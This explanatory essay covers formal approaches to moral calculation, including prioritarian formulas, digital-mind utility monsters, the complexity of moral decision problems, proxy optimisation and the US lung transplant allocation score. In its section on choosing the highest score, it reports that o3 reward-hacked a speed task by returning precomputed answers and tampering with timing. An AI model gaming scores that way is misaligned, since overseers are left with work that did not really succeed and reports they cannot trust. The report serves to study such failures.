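Suppose a town can spend a grant in three ways, which leave two residents, Dev and Elsa, with different levels of welfare:

| Option | Dev | Elsa | Sum | Sum of square roots | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concert hall | 100 | 4 | **104** | 12 | 4 |
| Bus service | 64 | 25 | 89 | **13** | 25 |
| Home care | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 | **36** |

A plain sum picks the concert hall, and a rule that looks first at the worst-off person picks home care. The bus service wins under a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives its general formula as

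V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where w is each person's lifetime welfare and g is a function that always rises but flattens out, such as the square root.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this view well known with a case from Thomas Nagel. A family can move to a suburb, which suits a healthy child, or to a city, where a sick child can get treatment. In Parfit's numbers, the suburb gives the healthy child 25 and the sick child 9, while the city gives them 20 and 10. The plain sum is higher for the suburb, 34 to 30, and so is the sum of square roots, 8 to 7.63. For the city to score higher, we need a function that flattens faster. With g(w) = −1/w, the city scores −0.150 and the suburb −0.151. Someone therefore has to choose how much priority a program gives to the worse off, because with a mild priority the suburb would still score higher.

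Giving priority to the worse off differs from valuing equality. Parfit compared it to altitude, since people high on a mountain would find it hard to breathe even if nobody were lower down. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must admit that making the healthy child as sick as the other would improve things in one respect, whereas a prioritarian sees no improvement because nobody gains.

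Like the plain sum, it also has the practical advantage that the program can leave out everyone its decision doesn't affect. Other rules lack this advantage, including one that multiplies the lowest welfare by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1. If a decision would move Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, whether it raises the total under this rule depends on the welfare of a stranger named Rick. The total rises from 390 to 392 if Rick has 70, but falls from 230 to 228 if he has 10, although the decision does nothing to him. A program using this rule would need data on people on the other side of the world, and even people long dead.

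Considering only the worst off is a simple but extreme rule. In the encyclopedia's example, Darsh and a large group all have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. One pill can either cure everyone else or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under the rule, Darsh gets the pill, however large the group is.

Prioritarians also have trouble with risk. Suppose we can either give two people 46 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20, so that each can expect 50. The square roots add up to 13.42 for the toss and 13.56 for the certain option, so the rule picks 46 each, although each person's expected welfare is higher with the toss. If expected welfare is the right guide for each of them, this breaks Harsanyi's third premise. One could instead take the square root of each person's expected welfare, which favours the toss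 by 14.14 to 13.56. But then the program chooses the toss even though the result is certain to score lower than 46 each, whichever way the coin lands.

### Welfare, capacity and happiness ahead

All these rules start from how well people are doing. *A Computational Basis for Morality* proposed sorting people by how much happiness they are capable of and how much they probably have ahead of them. Current and future welfare can rank people very differently. Suppose Rosa is 78 and has 10 years left at a welfare of 7 per year, while her grandson Leo is 8 and has 70 years left at 6 per year. Rosa ranks slightly higher on current welfare, but Leo ranks far higher on future welfare, with 420 units to her 70.

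Suppose Leo and another person are drowning, only one can be saved, and Leo has more happiness ahead of him. A plain sum favors saving Leo because the rescue would preserve that happiness. If they both have toothache instead, and one painkiller would do either of them the same amount of good, a plain sum gives no reason to prefer either. A list that ranks people by the happiness ahead of them would still put Leo first, and would do so for every painkiller, meal and hospital bed until he grew old. The list gives him priority for every benefit because of his future happiness, even though that happiness affects how much good a rescue does and not how much good a painkiller does.

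Sorting by capacity has a similar effect on disabled people. Someone with severe lifelong depression may have little capacity for happiness, and someone with advanced dementia may have little capacity for choice. Both would rank low even when a treatment would help them more than anyone else. Adding up benefits requires only the change in welfare that each option would cause. Capacity affects how large those changes can be, but it doesn't need to be counted separately unless it also affects how much a being matters.

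### Degrees of moral status

Shelly Kagan thinks it does. As Shulman and Bostrom (2020) report in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Kagan would multiply the importance of an interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, by the moral status of whoever has it. Status depends on a being's psychological abilities and potential. The total then becomes

V = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

where s is each being's status. If a mouse has a status of 0.1 and a person has 1, relieving the same amount of pain does ten times as much good for the person.

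One of Kagan's arguments draws on priority. A mouse's life, however good it is for a mouse, probably contains far less welfare than an ordinary human life. Suppose the mouse has 1 unit and the person has 100. If we add the square roots of their welfare, one more unit for the mouse raises the total by 0.41, and one more for the person raises it by 0.05. If mice have the same status as people, we should apparently spend most of our resources on mice, even before counting how many there are. Kagan finds this unbelievable and concludes that mice have a weaker claim. A utilitarian who uses a plain sum can avoid the problem without degrees of status, because one unit counts the same for both.

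Peter Singer defends the opposing view that equal amounts of suffering matter equally. If two pains are equally intense and last equally long, a being's ability to do algebra seems irrelevant to how bad its pain is. Rethink Priorities also assumed this when it estimated animals' welfare ranges. A programmer who also weights such estimates by moral status may count the same abilities twice. If a hen's worst pain is a third as intense as a person's because her mind is simpler, and her status is set at a third of a person's for the same reason, her worst pain counts for only a ninth as much as a person's.

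Degrees of status are also hard to confine to animals. Psychological abilities vary among people, and a formula that tracked them closely would give some adults more weight than others. Kagan tries to prevent this by using a few broad levels, so that small differences don't matter. But it is hard to see why a difference that doesn't matter within a level should matter a great deal when it crosses the boundary between two. The scale may also extend above human beings. Some philosophers hold that people have full moral status and nothing could have more, while Kagan accepts that a being with superhuman abilities might. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, treats the basis of moral standing and the sources of well-being as separate questions. It lists what we would owe to beings with superhuman capacities for well-being as an open question.

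### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from people's sacrifices than they lose. If we should maximise the sum of welfare, we should apparently sacrifice ourselves to it. Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. But he thought that a very large population could produce the same result, and that such a population is easy to imagine.

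Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make the problem real. They assume that suitably designed computers could be conscious. Such minds could be copied as easily as other software, and might run thousands of times faster than a brain, so they could have thousands of years of experience in one year. Their experiences might also be more pleasant, because an engineer could leave out the imbalance between human pain and pleasure. Evolution would have favored making pain stronger, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal can improve them as much.

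Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare a super-beneficiary, and one with superhuman moral status a super-patient. The first is enough to cause trouble even if everyone has equal status. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. Suppose, then, that a digital mind gets 120 units of welfare from each unit of resources and a person gets 1. If there are 100 units to divide, the rules above give the person these shares:

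| Rule | One person and one digital mind | One person and a million digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 0.8 | less than 0.000001 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 0.0001 |
| Worst off first | 99.2 | 0.012 |

Under the plain sum, the person gets nothing in either case. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, humanity as a whole should likewise hand over everything and die out if it is no longer useful. Giving stronger priority to the worse off protects the person against a single efficient mind. If the worst off come first, the person even gets more resources than the mind, because the person needs 120 times as much to reach the same welfare. But none of these rules protects the person much if the mind is copied.

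Capping how much any one being can add to the total would stop a single being from dominating it, but a million copies of that being could still add up to a million times the cap. And once someone reached the cap, curing their headache would add nothing to the total. A combined cap for all digital minds would limit the effect of copying, but once the group reached it, rescuing another million of them would add nothing either. Another option is to rescale every being's preferences to the same range, so that nobody's count for more than anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat, if it has preferences at all, might then get as much weight as a person.

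Averaging scores instead of adding them would remove the reward for making copies with average welfare. But Parfit pointed out that whether it is good to have a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Heitzig and Potham's formula for power goes further than averaging, since every additional person lowers its total.

Equal shares of money fail in another way. Suppose a government has 1 million dollars a month for 1,000 people, each of whom needs 500 dollars to live. Everyone gets 1,000. If 9,000 digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets 100, which is far less than a person needs but well above the 4 dollars or so that a digital mind needs. Dividing the money to give equal benefits would send nearly all of it to the digital minds. To prevent this, the government would have to favour people over beings with at least as strong a claim, or limit the copying of digital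 minds. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair, because we would probably accept limits on our own reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

They also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. By the plain sum, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. If digital minds make the world vastly richer, it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything. A program that maximised the sum would still reject the compromise, because the last 0.01% would do more good if it went to the digital minds. The case for the compromise rests on doubt about which moral theory is right and on the value of avoiding conflict, and the formula includes neither.

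### The separateness of persons

John Rawls thought that adding welfare across people was a mistake even without utility monsters. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that utilitarians take a principle that makes sense for one person and apply it to a whole society. A person can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the person who suffers also benefits. But if the town builds the concert hall, Elsa is left with 4 so that Dev can have 100. Neither of them receives the total of 104, and Dev's gain does not compensate Elsa.

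Rawls proposed choosing principles for society as if we didn't know who we would be. Harsanyi had used much the same idea, but gave the chooser an equal chance of being each person. With Dev and Elsa, the chooser's expected welfare is 52 with the concert hall, 44.5 with the bus service and 36 with home care. A chooser who is neutral about risk picks the hall, and one who maximises the average square root of welfare picks the bus service. Rawls rejected the use of equal probabilities and thought the chooser should pick the option whose worst outcome is best, which here is home care. Ignorance of who we are therefore doesn't by itself count for or against adding, because the result depends on how we think people should choose when they have so much to lose.

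Utilitarians reply that any workable policy imposes losses on some people to benefit others. Town planners build roads knowing that somebody will probably die on them. Prioritarians also accept such trades, though at a different rate, and refusing all of them would mean that Darsh's slightly worse headaches outweigh any number of cures. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects every trade between people, but it doesn't show that one person's loss should be traded one for one against another's gain.

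Harsanyi's theorem provides a second reply. Its premises start from what is good for Ann and what is good for Bob, rather than treating society as one large person with interests of its own. The moral ranking can't favour an option that is worse for one of them and no better for the other. But if the scales have no upper limit, the resulting formula still lets a large enough gain for Ann outweigh any loss to Bob. Rawls objects to that trade, and starting from each person's good doesn't compensate Bob for his loss.

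In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit questioned whether the boundary between people is as important as Rawls assumed. He argued that you are connected to yourself in forty years by overlapping memories, intentions and traits, which can weaken with time. If being the same person consists only of these connections, burdening your distant future self is a little like burdening somebody else. This may make it easier to accept trades between people. But as Parfit recognised, it could equally make us more reluctant to accept trades within a life, such as a miserable childhood in return for a comfortable old age. A program based on the second view would need to give priority to the worst periods of each life as well as to the worst-off people, and could no longer start by adding up each person's years.

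## Running the model on a computer

Even if everyone agreed on the weights and on a rule for adding across individuals, a program would still have to work out which things in the world have scores, obtain those scores, predict how each available action would change them, and choose an action. JEREMY did the arithmetic and chose the highest-scoring action, but its user supplied everything else.

### Finding the inputs

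Sweeney's "ethics calculator" is a more ambitious design, a framework with a small demonstration version in Python. Sweeney hopes a future AI system could use it to make decisions. The calculator is meant to find the option with the highest expected long-term value. Sweeney defines value as how useful something is in supporting life and positive experiences. The calculator starts from a list of basic "value destructions", such as pain and death, and a list of "value builds". Other acts are broken down into these items. For example, burning down someone's house involves destroying property and violating property rights, and it may also involve pain, lasting illness or death.

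Sweeney chose the weights to match personal moral intuitions. Rights get a lot of weight so that an AI system wouldn't violate them on a huge scale for the greater good. Sweeney also had to revise the scoring to avoid counting the same value twice. If saving a life is worth 100 points, a program can score the rescue as 100 and doing nothing as 0, or the rescue as 0 and doing nothing as −100. Scoring them as 100 and −100 counts the life twice. Sweeney first avoided this by fixing "do nothing" at zero, then rewrote the lists in January 2024 so that no item was simply the opposite of another.

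Some of the planned inputs are themselves moral judgments. Sweeney's provisional list of what might determine the value of a human life includes the person's positive experiences, value to other people, earning potential and attractiveness. A program that used attractiveness would sometimes rescue one stranger rather than another because of their looks.

A commenter objected that the program's variables had suggestive names but nothing to connect them to reality. The program would do the same sums if someone renamed its "pain" variable "rainfall". Sweeney replied that an advanced AI system could later work out how to connect the calculator to its own picture of the world. Another commenter suggested checking the weights against the damages that civil courts award for different injuries. This would compare the weights with something observable, but a good match wouldn't show that they are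 morally correct.

Much of the first objection no longer applies to current language models. Given a report that a house is on fire and a man is asleep upstairs, a language model can enter one person at risk, a high chance of death if nobody acts, and serious damage to property, without anyone writing a rule for recognising a fire. It can also suggest a number for how much a burn hurts, but that number comes from what people have written about burns, and the language model cannot measure this man's pain. The report may also be wrong, or its author may want a particular result. With the earlier weights, an error of one point in E changes V by 0.5, which is enough to reverse the order of two people who score 6.6 and 6.3.

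*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models with people on how to allocate scarce resources. The models can seem to agree with people in clear cases but differ sharply from them in contested ones. This limits their usefulness as a source of inputs, since people mostly need help with the contested cases.

### Deciding what has welfare

A language model can pick out the man in the burning house because people already divide the world into men, dogs and furniture. The laws of physics don't include these categories. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) tried to define everyone's welfare without assuming who "everyone" is. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences.

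Oesterheld replaced the real world with a cellular automaton, a set of cells, each in one of a few states, that change step by step according to fixed rules. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is either on or off, and some patterns travel across the grid or produce other patterns. The rules don't specify which patterns are agents or what those agents want.

His solution is to treat every finite group of cells as a possible agent, which he calls a structure. He then considers every possible utility function u, meaning every way of giving a number to each complete history of the world. Bayes' rule determines how far each one counts as the structure's own:

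P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational being would choose this structure if it wanted u to be as high as possible. P(u) is how plausible it is to begin with that the being has this goal, and it is higher for simpler goals.

For example, suppose a structure moves towards warm cells, and the only candidates for its goal are staying warm, with a starting probability of 0.2, and not caring about anything, with 0.8. A being that wanted warmth would choose this structure with probability 0.03, and an indifferent one would choose it with probability 0.0025. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.006 and 0.002, so the probability that the goal is warmth rises to 0.006/0.008 = 0.75. If the actual history scores 8 for warmth and 0 for indifference, the structure's welfare is 0.75 × 8 = 6.

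This method doesn't credit a structure with wanting whatever happens around it. Disorder increases almost everywhere, so a being that wanted more of it could have chosen nearly any structure, and the probability of its choosing this particular one is tiny. Total welfare is then the sum over every structure that exists at any time:

Total = Σ (time steps) Σ (structures) Σ (utility functions) P(u | structure) × u(history)

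This definition is precise, but no computer can apply it, even to a toy world. Oesterheld suggests measuring a goal's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and no algorithm can find that length in every case. The sum may also be infinite, or its value may depend on the order in which the terms are added. Just 30 cells contain more than a billion possible structures, many of which overlap. A creature and the same creature without one of its cells both count towards the total as separate structures. Oesterheld relies on the irrelevant structures turning out to be indifferent to everything, but he admits that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result, which is hard to check because nobody can run the calculation.

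Applying the formula to the real world would require translating it into actual physics and knowing the state of every particle. It would also require an exact theory of rational choice, because P(structure | u) depends on what a rational being would choose, and philosophers still disagree about that. The formula also doesn't specify which units to use when comparing different beings, a problem Oesterheld sets aside.

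A programmer could avoid most of this by listing the beings that count and letting a language model recognise them. That is far more practical, but the program then relies on human opinion about which beings have welfare, which Oesterheld was trying to do without.

### Predicting and comparing outcomes

Suppose the program has a list of beings and a score for each. It now has to find the best thing to do, and the difficulty depends on how the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. Computer scientists sort problems into classes:

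- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n or n². People often call these problems tractable.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP.
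- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of them are PSPACE-complete.
- An undecidable problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer in every case.

Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) was an early attempt to place moral theories in these classes. Reynolds defined the conditions an action must meet under each theory and analysed how long a computer would take to check them. Hedonism was easier to check than consequentialism and deontology (the view that morality consists of duties or rules), which were in equivalent classes.

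Stenseke took the analysis much further. These are some of the main results in his survey, many of which come from earlier work in computer science:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of n actions when the value of each is known | About n steps |
| Pick the best combination of n actions when they affect one another | Up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check |
| Calculate exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes | NP-hard, and so is approximating them |
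| Plan a fixed number of steps ahead while seeing only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete |
| Find the best such plan with no end date | Undecidable |
| Find the highest total welfare that people can reach when nobody gains by changing strategy alone | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |

The additive model makes only the first task easy. It adds the scores of different beings, but the effects of different actions don't necessarily add up. Two drugs might each raise a patient's B by 2 but kill her if she takes both, so the program has to consider combinations of actions, as with the salad bar. At a billion combinations per second, checking every combination takes about 13 days for 50 possible actions, 37 years for 60 and 37,000 years for 70. If the order of the actions also matters, four actions give 64 possible plans instead of 15.

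Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that the time needed to check a plan against a deontological rule grows only in proportion to the plan's length, whereas checking it by their utilitarian standard is PSPACE-complete. This differs from Reynolds's result because the answer depends on how one turns a theory into a problem for a computer. Stenseke points out that a rule such as "do not harm others" is simple only for someone who can already tell what would cause harm. For a car, the rule mostly means not hitting people, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways, and predicting them raises the problem of causes and effects again.

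Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right if a perfect machine must find the best action in every possible case. But complexity classes describe how hard the worst cases become as problems grow, and many real decisions are small or have a structure that makes them easier. Route planners find good delivery routes, although finding the shortest route through many stops is NP-hard. Stenseke also proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should require only calculations that its followers can do. On that view, these results count against a theory that requires people or machines always to find the best action.

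### How many beings, and how far ahead

A program that can't consider everything has to leave something out. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues describe the choice as one between breadth and depth. Breadth, b, is the number of separate beings or groups in the program's picture of the world plus the number of relationships between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead the program looks. Their simplest cost formula is

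Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of describing the situation, and the second is the cost of working out what happens next.

Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the program has 1,000 units of computing available. With a breadth of 10 it can look 99 steps ahead, since 10 + 10 × 99 = 1,000. With a breadth of 100 it can look only 9 steps ahead, and with 500 only one. Relationships increase the breadth quickly. If everyone in a group of 44 affects everyone else, the 44 members and 946 pairs give a breadth of 990, and the program can't look even one step ahead. The formula also underestimates the computing needed, because it leaves out the search through many possible plans.

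Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the danger of looking only a short way ahead with an invented social network that has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction just the extremists or the connector as well. Welfare falls as opinions become more extreme and further apart, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The totals below are negative because the welfare function counts only harms:

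| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A program that looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because the backlash comes after those two steps. The long-run loss is about 0.32. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the program treats the extremists and the connector as one group to save computation, it must sanction all of them or none, so it can't take the best option of sanctioning only the extremists.

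In this example the program has the true welfare function and an exact forecast of the network's behavior. A real program would also have errors in both, and looking further ahead with a bad forecast might not help. More computing power would let it increase both breadth and depth, but it would still have to divide its effort between them. How it does this is also a moral choice, because a program that groups all of a hospital's patients together can't account for one who needs something different.

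Kanwal and colleagues suggest that some moral disagreement comes from people dividing their effort differently. Two people with the same values may reach opposite conclusions because one considers more people and the other thinks further ahead. They extend this idea to moral theories, treating utilitarianism as a strategy with high breadth and contractualism as one with low breadth and high depth. Contractualism looks for the strongest objection that any individual could make. They call these descriptions caricatures. Many contractualists would also deny that they are approximating a sum, and would reject the sum even with unlimited computing power.

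### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) raises a broader objection, based on the halting problem. A computer has no general way to determine beforehand whether a calculation will finish or run forever. The paper treats this as a basic limit on all artificial agents and compares its significance to that of Descartes's "cogito, ergo sum". A machine that can't determine whether it will ever reach a moral verdict might seem unfit to make moral decisions.

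But Turing's theorem rules out only a method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. We can still tell for some programs, and one running the additive model will stop after about six million operations for a million beings. For harder problems, the programmer can set a time limit and have the program return the best option it has found so far, much as people do when they have to decide before they have finished thinking.

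Undecidability affects anyone who wants a perfect plan with no end date, as Stenseke's survey found. A good approximation may still be possible if welfare has limits and later welfare counts for less, as in M*. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps accounts for at most about 0.5% of the largest possible difference between two plans. But the number of plans is a practical problem, because two possible actions at each step give about 10¹⁵ plans for those 50 steps.

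A stronger version of the argument concerns checking whether an AI system is safe. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start with a function that approves or rejects each output of a system. They prove that no checker can determine, for every possible system, whether the function would approve all its outputs. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker passes it and behaves well if the checker fails it, so the checker would be wrong either way.

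We can still build systems that we can check. Melo and colleagues note that a standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2ᴸ of them, and in principle we could test them all. With only 100 bits, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second. A faster method is to run the approving function on each output and replace any output it rejects with a safe one. This works for any system that always stops, so an AI agent that runs a network repeatedly needs a limit on the number of rounds. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest part in practice is writing the approving function. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and Turing's theorem doesn't affect that decision.

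*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that if an AI system never makes false claims and people trust it not to, there are planning problems that a person can provably solve and the system can't. This complicates the reply that people have exactly the same limits. Self-reference explains how a person can solve a problem that the system can't. Suppose a program stops if the system predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the system predicts that it will stop. Either prediction would be false, so a system that makes no false claims must give no prediction. A person who trusts the system knows that it will give none, and can work out what the program does in that case.

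The person has an advantage here because the problem is about the system. A similar problem could be written about a person. Alice can't correctly answer the question "Will Alice answer 'no' to this question?", but someone else might do so easily. People and machines may therefore fail on different problems, but deciding who should get a hospital bed rarely involves a puzzle about the decision-maker's own predictions.

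### Choosing the highest score

The program's score for each option is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what we care about. If the program picks the option with the highest score, it may pick one whose score does not match its moral value.

Errors in the inputs alone can make a program overestimate the value of the option it picks. Suppose 100 options all have a true value of 5, and the program's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. This is 2.5 points too high, because the program has picked the option with the largest positive error. The average overestimate grows as more options are added.

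Leaving out a feature can do more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave an early general statement of the problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They describe the world by a set of features and assume that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually one feature can rise only if another falls. A program keeps changing the world to raise a score that includes only some of the features. They proved that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were any higher, the program could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the score.

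For example, suppose a care home has eight hours of staff time a week for each resident, and each hour raises the resident's score for body, experience, choice or friendship by one point. The additive model counts the first three, with the usual weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, but leaves out friendship. Suppose the true value of a resident's life is the sum of the square roots of all four scores.

| Body | Experience | Choice | Friendship | V | True value |
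|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | **5.66** |
| 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 4.90 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | **4.00** | 2.83 |

At first, V and the true value rise together, so the manager has reason to think the program is working. After that, V doubles from 2 to 4 while the true value halves. Friendship falls to zero because V leaves it out, as the theorem predicts. Body and choice fall to zero because an hour spent on experience always adds more to V than an hour spent on either of them, however much experience the resident already has. The formula would therefore need diminishing returns as well as a term for friendship.

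Because friends make people happy, a program that raises E would keep arranging visits, but only as long as visits raised E the most per hour of staff time. If a sedative or a television raised it more, the visits would stop. The result can also be much worse than in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the true value falls without limit. This would happen here if we used logarithms instead of square roots, because the logarithm of friendship falls towards minus infinity as friendship approaches zero.

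Recent AI systems show how poorly a score can reflect what it is meant to measure. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster. The model found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. The "euphorics" from 2026 are closer to our subject, since their designers were maximising a measure of AI wellbeing. In both cases, a strong search found high scores that the measure's designers wouldn't have counted as success, though neither case involved a program running a care home.

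One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the program leave the missing features as they are. In the care home, it could then move only the hours that don't go to friendship. This prevents the worst results, but the programmer needs a way to detect changes in features that nobody thought to list. The remedy also rules out improvements, such as cutting visits from five hours to two when a resident badly needs physiotherapy.

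The other remedy is to let people revise the formula as they go. The manager might notice that residents have become lonely and add friendship to the formula before visits reach zero. This works best when changes are slow, visible and reversible. A program that makes thousands of decisions an hour could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed, and revising the formula can't help a resident who has already died.

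A program can also search less hard for the highest-scoring action. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers", programs that take a set of ordinary actions, such as those a competent person might choose, and pick at random from the top 10% by score. Each action in that group is then ten times as likely to be picked as it would be if the program chose at random from the whole set. So if a random choice from the whole set carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the score leaves out. However, a quantilizer will rarely find an exceptionally good action, and the limit on its risk depends on how safe the original set is.

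## Moral scores already calculated by computers

Hospitals in the United States already rely on a program that ranks people by a weighted sum. When a donor's lungs become available, it scores every medically suitable patient out of 100, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The people who run this system had to choose features, scales and weights, as anyone using the additive model would.

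### Lung transplants

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs, introduced the score in March 2023. Before that, the computer sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them only within each group. A very sick patient at 251 miles could rank below a much healthier one at 249. The new method, called continuous distribution, adds all the factors into one score. OPTN (2021) chose lungs to go first partly because it already had formulas for how long a patient would probably live with and without a transplant.

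HRSA's *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score* sets out the arithmetic. (HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, is the federal agency that oversees OPTN.) Each attribute gets a rating from 0 to 100%, and the computer multiplies the ratings by the weights and adds up the results. The weights changed in May 2026:

| Attribute | Old weight | Current weight |
|---|---|---|
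| Urgency: short expected survival in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Joined the waiting list before turning 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
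| Height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |

Expected survival after a transplant is scored on a linear scale from 0 to 1,826 days (five years), so we can convert other weights into days. Joining the list as a child counts as much as about 1,461 extra days of expected survival (18.89/23.61 × 1,826). Having donated an organ counts as much as 365 extra days.

Urgency has a curved scale. If a patient will probably live for d days of the next year without a transplant, the rating is

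(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Someone who will probably live for half the year gets (5 − 1)/24, or a sixth, of the points. Most of the points go to people who may die before they get another offer.

Suppose a donor with type O blood dies 40 nautical miles from Sam's hospital and 800 from Nora's. Both patients can accept that blood type. They are adults of the same height with diseases in the same group, so the table omits their height points, which are equal. Neither has problem antibodies or has donated an organ.

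| | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 120 | 300 |
| Expected days alive in the five years after one | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Blood type | O | A |
| Points for urgency | 7.55 | 0.76 |
| Points for survival after a transplant | 15.52 | 20.69 |
| Points for blood type | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Points for distance | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| Total | 34.54 | **36.50** |

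Sam gets the first offer, although Nora would probably die much sooner without a transplant. He gains eight points on distance, which has nothing to do with how much either of them matters. The score ranks people for one pair of lungs, and the order could reverse the next day if a donor died near Nora.

### How OPTN chose the weights

OPTN (2020) asked the transplant community to compare the score's goals in pairs, such as medical urgency and survival after a transplant. Valapour and colleagues report that after several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers people's priorities from their choices, the three biological attributes made up 15% of the score and patient access 20%. Patient access, which covers children and past donors, rose to 25% in the final policy.

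The lung committee wanted to see the consequences before it set the other weights, so Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of the score using patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Physician's Weekly reports that in the simulations, deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47% compared with the old system. They fell most when distance counted for less and urgency for more. When urgency and later survival had equal weight, more transplants went to the patients with the best chance of surviving afterwards. The committee still had to decide how many deaths on the list it would accept for better survival after surgery.

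### Results since 2023

The results have been fairly good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, describes early studies in which transplant rates rose, deaths on the waiting list fell, and short-term survival after surgery did not get worse. Access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with antibodies. Patients were still at a disadvantage if they had type O blood or very many antibodies, or if their hospital turned down more of the organs it was offered.

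A modelling error partly caused the problem for type O patients. They can accept only type O lungs, which patients of every other type can also accept. The old system protected them by giving priority to patients with the donor's exact blood type. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha recalls that the simulations underestimated the harm of dropping this rule. Transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the launch, and OPTN rescaled the blood type points in September 2023.

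A bigger problem was that the organisations that place organs were increasingly ignoring the ranked lists. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, they skipped patients for 19% of deceased-donor transplants across all organs in 2024. HRSA found that the rise in skipping for lungs coincided with the new score. If the first ten patients on a list are at ten distant hospitals, working through the list presumably takes longer, and it becomes more tempting to call a nearby surgeon who will accept the organ.

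In November 2025, OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight for distance from 10 to 15 and shrink the others in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) also gives a new distance scale, which falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. According to the board minutes (OPTN, 2025), the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with a change at that point, because skipping was already declining and a change might have unintended consequences. It advised the board to go no higher than 15 if the board insisted on acting, because waiting-list deaths rose in the model at higher weights.

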